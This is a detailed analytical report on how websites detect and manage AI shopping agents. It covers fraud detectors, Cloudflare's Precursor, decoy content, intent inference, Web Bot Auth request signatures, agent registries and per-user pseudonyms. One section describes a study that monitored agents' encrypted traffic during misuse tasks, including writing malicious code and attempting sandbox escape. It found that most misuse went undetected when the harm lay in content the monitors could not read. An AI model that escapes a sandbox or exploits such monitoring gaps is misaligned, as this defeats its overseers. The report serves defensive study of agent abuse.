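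Having an employee review a suspicious payment also costs money, and agents can make payments far too small to justify that cost. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007. They assume a review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. When they ran their fraud detectors on test traffic containing $18 of payments, the total cost was $138, including $123 for reviews. They calculate that the detectors would break even at a median payment of about five cents. Below that, it makes more sense to review an agent's whole record than any one payment.

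### Risk now and trust over time

Lee and Elmore distinguish risk, the chance that a particular request or action is harmful, from trust, which a visitor builds through past conduct. Their example is someone who rings a doorbell repeatedly late at night. The ringing is alarming until the householder checks the camera and sees a best friend from next door.

Trust sets the starting odds that a visit is abusive, and the risk then changes as evidence arrives. Suppose an agent's record suggests that one in 1,000 of its visits is abusive, so the odds start at 1 to 999. If it tries forty account names in a minute, the factor of 50 raises the odds to 50 to 999, or about 5%. A stranger who did the same would be at about 51%. The trusted agent might narrowly avoid a block at the checkout, which is reasonable if it is working for a company that manages forty accounts. But a thief using the same agent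 would benefit from the same low starting odds. Akamai warns that scalpers could exploit an agent's reputation in this way, and wants sites to be able to block the user responsible without blocking the agent for everyone. To do that, a site has to know which user is behind each visit.

Cloudflare's main tool for judging a whole session is Precursor, which it began offering to all customers on 13 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). As Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor*, Cloudflare adds a script to the site's pages that records pointer movements, the timing of keystrokes (but not which keys the visitor presses), whether the page is visible and which part of it is selected. The script periodically sends this data to Cloudflare, where programs compare the different streams. Keystrokes, for example, should arrive only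 while a text box is selected.

Precursor also relies on the mechanics of the human body. People move a mouse in slight arcs because the wrist pivots, and even a steady hand trembles. Automation tools tend to draw straight lines or mathematically perfect curves. A tool can imitate a person for a few seconds, but Elmore and Wolters argue that doing so for a whole visit is much harder. Precursor uses its findings to update the visitor's bot score during the session, and reloading the page doesn't clear them.

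The site's owner chooses how strict Precursor is. Cloudflare's *Precursor* describes a mode that works in the background and a stricter one that makes visitors without a valid session complete a quick challenge. An owner can use the first on most pages and the second at the checkout, which fits the different thresholds for reading and paying. Cloudflare can also challenge a visitor again later in the same session.

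Lee and Elmore report 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, an average of about 2,800 per zone. A zone is roughly one website's domain. These figures show how widely sites use Precursor, but they don't measure its accuracy. They also don't show how many visitors it checked, because the script reports repeatedly during a visit. Lee and Elmore also found that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a session, but they give no figure for this.

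Sessions that pass from a person to an agent are a problem for Precursor because its signals show only whether a visitor moves like a person. Choudhary and colleagues found that agents can be detected mostly by the software that clicks for them, which is the same for an honest errand and a theft. If a woman picks out a teapot herself and then asks her agent to pay, the session stops looking human at the checkout, where the site's owner is most likely to have chosen strict treatment. Lee and Elmore recognise that owners need to understand intent in such cases, and they propose using BotBase, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents, which tracks whether each one identifies itself honestly and behaves as expected. Cloudflare therefore judges purpose largely by an operator's declaration and record, and very little by how the pointer moves.

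Lee and Elmore nevertheless call Precursor's checks trust-based and CAPTCHAs risk-based, which doesn't fit their own definitions very well. According to Elmore and Wolters, Cloudflare does not tie Precursor's signals to accounts or lasting profiles, so a visitor can't use them to build a reputation from one month to the next. Precursor estimates risk, as a CAPTCHA does, but from more evidence.

### Responses short of a block

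A site can serve, challenge or block a visitor, but it can also slow it down, put it in a queue or feed it false content. A queue suits harmless agents when more arrive than the server can handle, since each one still gets its answer. Lee and Elmore say that Cloudflare is building queues for legitimate automated traffic, such as agents that shop for a user, and that it planned to release them, along with other responses, in late 2026.

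Sites also need some variety in how they respond to attackers. If a site always sends the same error to requests it distrusts, an attacker can change one trait at a time until the error stops. Lee and Elmore call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". One of their remedies is to choose at random between blocking, challenging and allowing a suspected bot, so that an attacker learns less from each attempt. An attacker can still work out the pattern by repeating each attempt, but this takes more work. The random responses also affect users whose agents are wrongly suspected, who will find that the same shop works on some visits and fails on others.

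Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends bots false or useless material. Site owners will be able to choose an endless maze of linked pages, a summary of the real page that is useless for training AI, or false facts such as invented prices and stock levels. Invented prices are the most dangerous choice if the site has misjudged the visitor. A blocked agent can tell its user that the shop refused it, but an agent given a false price passes the error on, and the user may buy elsewhere or complain. If misleading a good visitor costs the shop ten times as much as refusing one, and V equals L, the threshold for sending false prices is 91%, compared with 50% for blocking.

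A site can also consider an agent's identity when choosing a response. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes rules that combine a risk score with the type of automation and the agent's name. When an agent looks fraudulent, the site can show a QR code that a person has to scan. This seems sensible when the agent's user is nearby, but it defeats the purpose of an agent meant to shop unattended overnight.

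### How well intent can be inferred

Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* argues that security should move from asking who a visitor is to asking why it has come, and calls intent "the most reliable signal of trust", but offers no measurements to support this.

The closest thing to an independent test appeared in October 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, asked how much an observer can learn about an agent's task from its encrypted network traffic. They recorded 3,114 runs by agents on 20 tasks. Seventeen of the tasks were ordinary work, such as answering questions or writing code, and three were misuse: attacking a practice website, writing malicious code and trying to escape from a sandbox, the closed environment in which a program runs. They then trained 13 existing traffic-analysis methods to separate malicious runs from harmless ones, using only details such as the size,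 direction and timing of packets.

All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but a program that called every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time, because the test contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. One method, AWF, also scored 90.4% and caught only three of the malicious runs. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17, with two false alarms.

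Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on the practice website but none of the malicious coding or sandbox escapes. An attack on a website shows up in network traffic because the agent scans pages and sends hostile requests. An agent that writes malicious code exchanges much the same traffic with its language model as one that writes a spreadsheet macro. Li and colleagues conclude that methods perform worst when the harm lies in content they can't read. Four other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so encrypted traffic still seems to contain some signs of misuse.

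These results call for some caution. The test included only 20 malicious runs, so each one counts for five percentage points. The runs of each task were split between training and testing, so the methods only had to recognise new runs of attacks they had already seen. The researchers also monitored the agent from its user's side, as an employer's security team might. A website can read the requests it receives, which helps, but it can't see the agent's traffic with its language model. That traffic was especially revealing in a related test, where methods had to tell five types of task apart. A website would therefore get different results, and ANT doesn't show whether they would be better or worse.

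*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a payment fraud detector caught every simulated case in which an agent exceeded its authority, but only 72% of compromised agents. Exceeding authority is probably easier to detect because a system can compare the payment with the permission. A compromised agent can misuse valid credentials, so its payments may pass every such comparison.

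Srivastava and Paul found the same divide when they generated artificial payment sessions from real payment statistics and inserted 20 kinds of fraud. They set their detectors to flag at most 10% of honest sessions in the training data, and the detectors flagged 6.5% in the test. The detectors caught every agent that claimed a false identity, which requires only comparing two names. But they flagged eight kinds of fraud no more often than honest sessions. They caught just 3% of sellers who charged 15–70% more than they had quoted, because about one honest purchase in seven also cost over 15% more than the quote.

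The detectors also caught every seller who deliberately charged twice for the same thing. They flagged nearly all the accidental double payments too, because the two look identical in the records. That is good enough for the customer, who wants the money back either way. A detector can often recognise an outcome without information about intent.

These results depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept. The detectors caught 26% of the attacks when false alarms were limited to 1%, and 69% when the limit was 20%, so a detection rate is of little use without its false-alarm rate. The results for each kind of fraud come from only about 30 sessions and could be off by nearly 20 percentage points. Srivastava and Paul work for a company in this business, Gordon AI, though it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many attacks its own detectors miss.

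### Measuring harm directly

Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026), in *Beyond Bot Labels*, ranked visits by the harm they did to a shop's cache, without considering intent. A cache keeps copies of recently requested pages so that the server can deliver them quickly. When it is full, each new page pushes out an old one. A scraper that reads thousands of obscure pages can push out the popular ones, so the next shopper who requests one has to wait.

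Researchers replayed 12.7 million requests to a Polish online shop from 2019 and 2020. When a shopper had to wait for a page because it was no longer in the cache, the researchers attributed the delay to the session that had pushed the page out. The worst 1% of sessions caused 48.8% of this delay. About half of that came from sessions whose User-Agent header did not name a bot. Some of these were probably disguised scrapers, since 75 of them used a browser's name but requested hundreds or even tens of thousands of different pages.

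Kim and colleagues then trained a model to predict this harm from a visitor's behaviour, without using its name. They simulated a mild response in which the server still answered the selected sessions but kept them out of the cache. Doing this for the 3,551 sessions the model selected raised the share of shoppers' requests that the cache could answer by 1.04 percentage points. Selecting visitors that called themselves bots raised it slightly more, by 1.12 points, but affected 166,622 sessions. About 0.3 points of the model's gain came only from counting a different set of shoppers.

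Better bot detection hardly helped shoppers. When the researchers raised a separate detector's score for recognising artificial bots from 0.77 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the gain for shoppers rose from 0.98 points to 1.00. Bots that are easy to recognise aren't necessarily the ones that cause the harm.

This is good evidence for judging outcomes, at least where a site can measure the harm itself. Harm was similarly concentrated at a second shop, and when the researchers removed 539 sessions from the replay one at a time, the effects mostly matched their ranking. But they scored each session after it had ended, using the whole log, whereas a shop would have to recognise damaging visits while they were happening. The data also come from before AI agents existed.

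### Accuracy claims from vendors

Almost all the evidence for the accuracy of commercial scores comes from the companies that sell them. Stripe reports in *How we built it* that its fraud detector, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. It also puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, so even if Radar caught every fraud, roughly half the payments it blocked would be legitimate. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch announces a score for whether a payment was made by a malicious bot rather than a customer's authorised agent. This is the distinction that matters here, but Bakouch gives no accuracy figure for the score.

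Google's numbers are hard to interpret. Zhen says Fraud Defense reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%, but doesn't describe the sites or the comparison. Google Cloud's *The trust platform for the agentic web* calls a score designed for account takeovers "400% more effective" at detecting them than standard bot scores, but doesn't define effectiveness. A model trained on stolen accounts plausibly finds them better than one trained to find bots, but the size of the advantage is unknown. Elmore and Wolters publish no error rates for Precursor.

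### Outcomes as labels

A model can learn to predict harm only if past visits are labelled as harmful or legitimate, and these labels come from what happened afterwards. Google Cloud asks sites to send back the identifier of an earlier assessment, marked as legitimate or fraudulent. A chargeback, in which the bank takes a disputed payment back from the shop, suggests fraud, as do spam complaints about a new account. If someone contacts support because they can't log in, the blocked attempt was probably genuine. A purchase suggests that a visitor suspected of scraping was a real customer.

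The last of these labels is awkward for agents. An agent that compares prices in ten shops and buys from one gets a favourable label from that shop but none from the other nine. Unless those nine have other evidence of good conduct, their models may learn to classify agents that leave without buying as scrapers.

Labels also arrive late. Google recommends sending them within seconds or minutes because they influence live detection, but a cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks. Manapat's team allowed about 60 days for disputes to arrive, so a model it deployed at the end of December was trained on no data from November or December. A chargeback can also be reversed, and Google Cloud has a separate label for those that are reversed because they turn out to be illegitimate.

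Blocking a visitor also prevents anyone from finding out what it would have done. Manapat describes a fraud model that performed much worse after Stripe retrained it following a year of blocking. This was mainly because the old model had blocked the clearest cases of fraud, leaving few for the new one to learn from, rather than because criminals had adapted.

Stripe solved this by letting some suspicious payments through on purpose. In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50, and the company lets a random 5% of them proceed. Of those 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 would have been fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and get through as usual. The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about one in five payments scoring above 50 is legitimate.

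The company accepts some real fraud to learn this. To limit its losses, it lets through more payments that score just above the threshold, where it is least sure, and hardly any that score near 100. A website could learn about agents the same way, and Cloudflare's random responses would produce suitable data if site owners recorded what happened next.

### How attackers adapt

Criminals also change their behaviour faster than labels arrive. Lee and Elmore write that bots adapt within hours or even minutes, which is why Cloudflare plans to replace its numbered model versions with a model that updates itself. An attacker who gets blocked for trying forty names in a minute can try two instead. Srivastava and Paul included this kind of fraud in their test, with payments split into amounts small enough to escape attention. Their detectors caught 53% of these cases, but none when the fraud rotated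 among different recipients.

If a site compares each visitor with its own past behaviour, a patient attacker can also manipulate that record. A seller can raise prices a little at a time until the higher price looks normal, and a thief can make small, legitimate purchases from a new account before using a stolen card.

Customers can also corrupt the labels. Where a bank can reverse a payment, Srivastava and Paul expect the easiest fraud to be falsely denying that a purchase was authorised. For example, a customer tells an agent to buy a television, receives it, then tells the bank that the agent acted without permission. The shop usually has no record of what the customer authorised, so it loses the money and reports the order as fraud. Training on that label makes the model more likely to flag an agent that did exactly what its user asked.

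## Signed requests that prove which company runs an agent

A site can give an agent credit for past good conduct only if it recognises the agent on its next visit. Operators that want their agents recognised usually put a name in the User-Agent header or publish a list of the IP addresses their agents use. Both are weak proof of identity. Anyone can copy a name into a header, and Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the header also serves another purpose. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to call itself Chromium so that pages display properly, which leaves it no reliable place to give its own name.

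IP addresses are harder to fake, because the server sends its reply to the address the request came from. But many operators rent machines from a cloud company, which owns the addresses and publishes its own list of them. An operator can publish the same addresses, but little ties them to that operator. If it gives up a machine and another customer rents the same address, that customer inherits the operator's good reputation until someone corrects the list. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Agents that run on users' own computers share those users' addresses, so no list can cover them.

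Sites can also look up the domain name linked to an IP address, a method called reverse DNS. In July 2025, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare told a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, that this method has operational problems, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). An operator could instead share a password with a few partner sites, but doing so with every site on the web would be impractical, and a leaked password gets harder to replace with each site that uses it.

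Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that uses digital signatures instead. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

### How an agent signs a request

The operator generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs each request with the private key. The IETF had already published a general method for signing requests, called HTTP message signatures. Web Bot Auth adds rules about which parts of a request a bot must sign and where a site can find the public key.

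The arithmetic depends on the type of key. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* instructs operators to use Ed25519, in which the private key yields a secret number a. The public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and aB means B added to itself a times. A computer can calculate A from a quickly, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from A to a. To sign a message M, the agent derives a new secret number r, calculates R = rB, and then calculates:

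S = r + H(R, A, M) × a

H is a hash function, which turns its inputs into a number that changes unpredictably if any character changes. The signature consists of R and S. The site, which knows everything except a and r, checks whether:

S × B = R + H(R, A, M) × A

The two sides are equal for a genuine signature, because multiplying the first equation by B gives the second. If someone alters the message, H changes and the check fails.

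Suppose an agent whose operator owns the domain agent.example opens a page about a blue teapot at shop.example. The request might look like this, with invented codes in place of the real, much longer ones:

```
GET /teapots/blue HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                       "signature-agent";key="sig1");
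                 created=1796472000;
                 expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="k7Qe...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:Zp4x...:
```

The top two lines are an ordinary request for a page. The Signature-Agent header gives the domain where the shop can find the operator's keys, Signature-Input lists what the agent signed, and Signature contains the signature itself. A request can carry several signatures, so the label sig1 shows that these three headers belong together.

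| Signed part | Value in this request | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | shop.example | Reuse of a copied signature at another site |
| `@method` and `@path` | GET and /teapots/blue | Reuse at the same shop to open another page or submit a form |
| `signature-agent` | agent.example | Replacement of the operator's domain with another |
| `created` and `expires` | Noon and 12:01 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Reuse after 12:01 |
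| `keyid` | A code computed from the public key | Use of the wrong key when the operator has several |
| `tag` | web-bot-auth | Confusion with a signature made for another purpose |

When the request arrives, the shop, or a company that filters its traffic, checks it as follows:

1. It reads the tag and the domain in the Signature-Agent header.
2. If it has no current key for that domain, it downloads the operator's directory and picks the key that matches `keyid`.
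3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.
4. It compares the creation and expiry times with its own clock.
5. It applies its policy, which might be to serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse it.

Sometimes the shop can't finish the check, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major recommend classing such a request as unverified, rather than valid or invalid, because the shop learns nothing about the sender from a failed download.

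### Copied signatures and stolen keys

The teapot request is stricter than the draft standard requires. An agent must sign either the site's name or the page's full address, but signing the method and path is optional. If it signs only the site's name, anyone who copies the request can reuse the signature to open any page or submit any form at that shop until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare says a minute is often enough.

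Encryption stops outsiders from reading a signed request in transit, so an attacker would have to copy it from somewhere like a log file or an intermediary server. A site can guard against copies by requiring a nonce, a random value that the agent uses only once, and rejecting any nonce it has already received. The site has to store every nonce until the signature expires and share the record among all its servers. Cloudflare doesn't check nonces, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

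The signature also leaves the body of a request unprotected unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body, and signs that too. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no body. An agent that buys things should sign one, because otherwise an intermediary could change the delivery address in the body of an order and the signature would still be valid.

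A stolen private key is more serious than a copied signature. The operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the directory expire. That could take a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's sample directory, and the protocol gives the operator no way to alert the sites. Meunier and Major write that only short signature lifetimes work faster. Short lifetimes limit the use of copied signatures, but it is hard to see how they would stop a thief who can sign new requests with new times.

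### Deciding whether to trust a key

A site can easily find the key because the request includes the domain where it is published. But downloading the key from agent.example shows only that whoever controls that domain published it. A fraudster can register a respectable-sounding domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

Jonathan Hoyland raised the related risk that anyone can publish anyone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from a November 2025 IETF meeting (IETF, 2025). Copying a public key doesn't let an impostor sign with it, but keys at the wrong address can still mislead a careless site. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and visits a shop, which saves the key. The fraudster then signs another request with the same key but names agent.example as the operator. If the shop searches its saved keys only by `keyid`, it finds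 the fraudster's key, confirms the signature and attributes the request to agent.example. The real operator can't notice, because the shop never contacts the operator's directory.

Since August 2026, the draft has required sites to look up the address and the key as a pair, which prevents this attack. Cloudflare also requires operators to sign the directory, so nobody can copy it and register in the operator's name.

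### An unfinished standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Meunier of Cloudflare announced the first versions in spring 2025, and the company presented the method publicly that May. The IETF then set up a working group, whose charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, set an April 2026 deadline for submitting specifications for approval. The group missed it, partly because members disagreed about the group's goals. At the November 2025 meeting, several members asked to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

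In June 2026, Meunier and Major published a renamed version, still labelled "informational", a category for documents that are not meant to become standards. Their August version moved to the standards track, absorbed a separate draft on key directories and added an explanation of what a signature proves. The working group adopted the draft on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change.

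The changes have already caused an incompatibility. In June 2026, Cloudflare instructed operators to send the Signature-Agent header in an older format and warned that requests in the newer one would fail, so it would have rejected the teapot request. The September draft, whose lead author works for Cloudflare, requires agents to use the newer format, though sites may accept either. An operator that wanted its agent recognized across Cloudflare's network therefore had to depart from the draft.

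Several companies sign anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, and so do agents that use Browser Rendering, Cloudflare's service for running browsers on its own machines. Google signs only part of its bot traffic, according to *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*, an undated blog post by the company NameOcean. Amazon has contributed to the standards work through an employee, Ulas Kirazci, who co-wrote a related draft. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports DataDome's finding that Meta began signing some requests from Muse and one of its crawlers around 12 October 2026 without announcing it. Few requests from Muse and the crawler were signed by the end of the month.

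Signing only some of an agent's requests gives a shop limited protection against impostors. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests a day under one agent's name. The real agent sends 900, of which two are abusive, and impostors send 100, all of them abusive. If the shop identifies the agent by name alone, 10.2% of the agent's requests appear abusive. If the agent signs every request, the shop can reject the 100 unsigned ones, and the agent's rate falls to about 0.2%. But if the agent signs only 90 of its requests, the unsigned ones include 810 from the real agent and 100 from impostors. The shop can't reject them all without rejecting most of the agent's real requests.

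### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare has long kept a public directory of "verified bots", which are bots it has checked and whose identity and purpose are disclosed. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate category for "signed agents". An agent qualifies if its end users generally direct it, the service it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it follows Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first group consisted of ChatGPT Agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

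Verified bots and signed agents differ in who directs their traffic. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot collects pages for OpenAI, so it is a verified bot. An agent that looks for a cheap flight to New York works for whoever asked for the flight. Cloudflare has products in both categories. Browser Rendering is a signed agent because customers decide what it does. URL Scanner, which uses Browser Rendering to inspect web addresses, is a verified bot because Cloudflare directs its traffic. It has its own signature so that sites can tell it from other users of Browser Rendering.

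A signature lets a site's owner make an exception for an agent. It doesn't make the agent look human to Cloudflare, which always gives Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, at the automated end of the scale. Lee announced that customers on Cloudflare's Enterprise plan would be able to write one rule for all signed agents, as they already could for verified bots. Anyone can look up the agents in the directory and see the traffic Cloudflare has observed from each.

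Following the policy is a condition of entry to the directory, so an agent that breaks it presumably loses its place. Lee does not explain how Cloudflare would establish a breach or how the operator could contest the decision, which matters a lot to a company whose customers depend on its agent having access.

### What a valid signature leaves unknown

Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at agent.example signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The site needs other information to link the domain to a company, which is easy if the domain is a famous company's main address and nearly impossible if someone registered it last week.

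A signature from even a well-known company doesn't show what the agent was sent to do. If the teapot buyer and the card thief both used ChatGPT Agent, both requests would carry a valid signature from OpenAI. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares such systems to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

The working group's charter excludes defining a vocabulary for bots' intents, tracking their reputations and authenticating the people who use them. An agent can still state its purpose in a header and include that header in the signature. The signature would prevent anyone from altering the statement in transit, but it wouldn't make the statement true. The signed statement might be useful afterwards, because an operator that declared "price comparison" and then bought up a shop's entire stock would find it hard to deny the declaration.

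When an agent runs in a rented browser, the signature may not identify the company that built the agent. A request signed by Browserbase, for example, could come from any of its customers. The draft allows the agent and the browser company to sign the same request, so that a site can recognise both. Meunier and Major caution that this shows only that both signatures were present, not that the agent's operator authorised the browser company to act for it. Neither signature identifies the user. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents, because a site deals with an intermediary and needs separate evidence to identify the person behind it.

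Abusers can also leave their requests unsigned. Most requests on the web are unsigned, including those from people using ordinary browsers, and Meunier and Major insist that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated or evading anything. A site therefore has to judge unsigned visitors as it did before, by their fingerprints and behaviour. An abuser who does sign can drop a domain once its reputation is ruined and start again with a new one. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this.

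Honest operators may have a reason not to sign, since Manus was probably blocked in the test by Wang and colleagues because it identified itself. If sites use signatures mainly to block agents more accurately, operators will be better off making their agents look like ordinary browsers. They will benefit from signing only if enough sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

Signatures are most useful for jobs that don't depend on knowing an agent's purpose. If one operator's agents overload a shop's site, the shop can set a single limit for all of them, even though their requests come from many addresses. It can also group its logs by operator, see which one causes the most load and keep recognising that operator after it moves to new machines. Six of the eight uses that Meunier and Major list only require recognising the same sender again. The other two, matching a crawler to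 its name in robots.txt and reading extra information signed by the operator, also require a domain name.

### Who decides which agents count

A signature identifies an agent, but most site owners won't have heard of most agents. They will probably rely on a list, and whoever keeps the list gains power over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate to keep it, because so many sites use its network. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a site need no prior relationship. Under Cloudflare's instructions, however, an operator that wants its agent recognised on sites that use Cloudflare has to submit its bot and key directory through Cloudflare's dashboard and wait for approval before sending verified requests.

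Critics at the November 2025 meeting thought this kind of arrangement would favour large companies. Daniel Gillmor said that if sites and disguised bots keep fighting each other anyway, Web Bot Auth might mainly create a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Alissa Cooper agreed that commercial companies would be fine and wanted the group to focus on independent operators with good aims and little money. She also doubted that identity was what sites needed, calling it a poor proxy for good behaviour. Nottingham, who presented the original case for the work, accepted that it risked centralisation, because reputation builds up over time and established bots would have more of it.

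This last point applies even if every list is fair. Suppose a site trusts an operator only after 10,000 visits without abuse. A large company might reach that number in an hour. A student's agent that makes 20 visits a day would need more than a year, and the site might turn it away too often in that time for it to build a record.

Gillmor also described a bot run by a consumer group such as Consumer Reports that checks whether a shop charges different people different prices. It has to look like an anonymous shopper, because a shop that recognises it can show it the better price. Samuel Schlesinger found the example compelling and said that letting sites block such a bot would be a bad outcome. Signing is voluntary, so the bot could stay unsigned, but that would help little if sites began to require signatures from all automated visitors. Eric Rescorla argued at the meeting that anonymous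 browsing is worth protecting, and has since proposed an alternative with Richard Barnes. Their *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes a way to admit wanted traffic and limit its rate without tying requests to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes each for their proposal and the signature draft at the July 2026 meeting.

Supporters of signatures can answer that the protocol gives Cloudflare no special position, because anyone may publish a registry of agents. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format for these registries. Each registry lists the addresses of key directories, and sites still download the keys from the operators themselves. A university could publish a list of research crawlers, and a consumer group could list shopping agents it had tested. A site could combine several lists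 or ignore them all.

This answers the technical half of the objection. Operators can sign requests without anyone's permission, and a rival registry can operate without Cloudflare's. But a registry has influence only if sites use it, and site owners tend to keep the settings their security company provides. In the June draft, Meunier and Major themselves wrote that the difficulty with relying on public lists is how they are governed and who controls entry to them. A Cloudflare customer can ask the company's support staff to switch off its verification, but must then check signatures and choose registries itself, which a large bank might do but a small shop probably won't.

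## Showing which person an agent acts for

A valid signature can show a shop that a request came from Meta or OpenAI, but not which of the operator's users, who may number in the millions, sent the agent. A shop that can't tell these users apart has to accept or refuse them all. When Cloudflare detects a known attack, its best response is often to block everything from the same source. Cloudflare acknowledges that if the source is an agent platform, this could also block honest users trying to order a pizza.

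Suppose 10,000 people use the same agent to visit a shop in one month. Of these, 9,980 make one honest visit each. The other 20 are thieves, who each test 200 stolen cards, one per visit. The shop receives 13,980 visits from the agent, and 4,000 of them, or 29%, are abusive, far above the 5% at which blocking made sense in the earlier checkout example. If the shop blocks the agent, it turns away 9,980 customers to stop 20 people. If it could tell the users apart, it could block each thief after three declined cards. The thieves would then test 60 cards instead of 4,000, and very few honest customers would notice.

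### A pseudonym and a record for each user

At an IETF meeting in Madrid in July 2025, Google's reCAPTCHA team asked for a way to show which user an agent acts for. Its slides, *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), describe agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation and argue that agents will need special treatment to succeed. The team wanted operators to separate their traffic by user and label each user's requests with a pseudonym, a code that stays the same between visits without revealing the user's name. A security service could then keep a reputation for each pseudonym and avoid penalising all of an operator's users for what a few did.

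The team didn't need or want to know users' real identities, and it didn't intend the pseudonyms for login or authorisation. A shop, for example, can refuse a returning card thief without learning the thief's name.

A new pseudonym has no record, so a site has to judge it partly by the operator's. One simple way to combine the two records is:

estimated risk = (a + k × m) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of visits the user has made, a is how many of them were abusive, m is the abusive share of all the operator's visits, and k sets how much weight the operator's record gets. If m is 2% and k is 50, the estimate for a new user starts at 2%. After 100 harmless visits, it falls to 0.7%. If the first visit is abusive instead, the estimate rises to 3.9%, and a second abusive visit raises it to 5.8%, which is enough for a block at the checkout.

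If 10% of an operator's visits are abusive, each of its new users starts with an estimated 10% chance of abuse. The shop would refuse them all at the checkout until they had made about 50 harmless visits to other pages. Pseudonyms therefore protect established users from their operator's bad reputation much better than they protect new ones.

Pseudonyms also work only if new ones are hard to get. A thief who loses each one after three declined cards needs 67 of them to test 200 cards. That is a nuisance if the operator asks every new user for a phone number or a paid subscription, but not if a script can open free accounts. The shop can't check how hard it is to get a new pseudonym, because the operator assigns them.

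The reCAPTCHA team listed other features as "nice to have". Because agents will pass work to other agents and tools, the team wanted sites to see the whole chain behind a request. It also wanted sites to be able to distinguish between agents that different customers build on one platform, such as two products based on Google's Gemini, while still knowing which platform they share. A site could then lower the reputation of one badly made agent without penalising the others on the same platform.

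### Telling the operator about abuse

A shop can block a pseudonym only on its own pages, but the operator can close the user's account and stop the abuse everywhere. The reCAPTCHA team therefore wanted a feedback channel for sites to report abusive visits to operators and for operators to warn sites. Google argues that both sides have reason to use it, since bad users damage the operator's reputation.

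An operator that receives such reports can notice patterns that no single shop would. A thief who tests two cards at each of 100 shops looks to each shop like a customer having trouble paying. If even ten of the shops report the declined payments, the operator can link those payments to the same account.

The slides give no format for the reports, and the harder problem is agreeing on what counts as abuse. A shop that dislikes price comparison might report every agent that looks at 50 products and buys none. If the operator suspended users based only on the shop's report, it would be helping the shop punish people for shopping around. An operator that earns money from its heaviest users may instead be tempted to ignore reports about them. Payment disputes can arrive weeks after a visit, so the operator also has to keep a record of who was behind each visit for at least that long, which reduces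 users' privacy.

### Cloudflare's proposal

Cloudflare published a broader proposal by Bryan Becker on 5 November 2026. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as dealing mainly with agents that don't run on the user's device, such as Muse and OpenAI's dots. Like VPNs, these agents are intermediaries. A site that distrusted VPNs could block them and ask visitors to switch them off. Becker argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents, though he doesn't say when that will happen.

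His answer is the Intermediation Principle, which holds that the business relationship between a user and a site, and the security duties of everyone involved, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A shop that has banned a customer for refund fraud should be able to enforce the ban when the customer sends an agent, and a loyal customer who sends one should still get the usual discount. The agent's operator must be accountable too, because an agent can do things its user couldn't, such as working all night on many tasks at once.

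The principle is a reasonable starting point, but it helps less with mistakes that only an intermediary can make. If a woman's agent orders the wrong teapot, comparing the order to one placed by hand doesn't show how to divide the cost among her, the operator and the shop, because a mistake she made by hand would clearly be hers.

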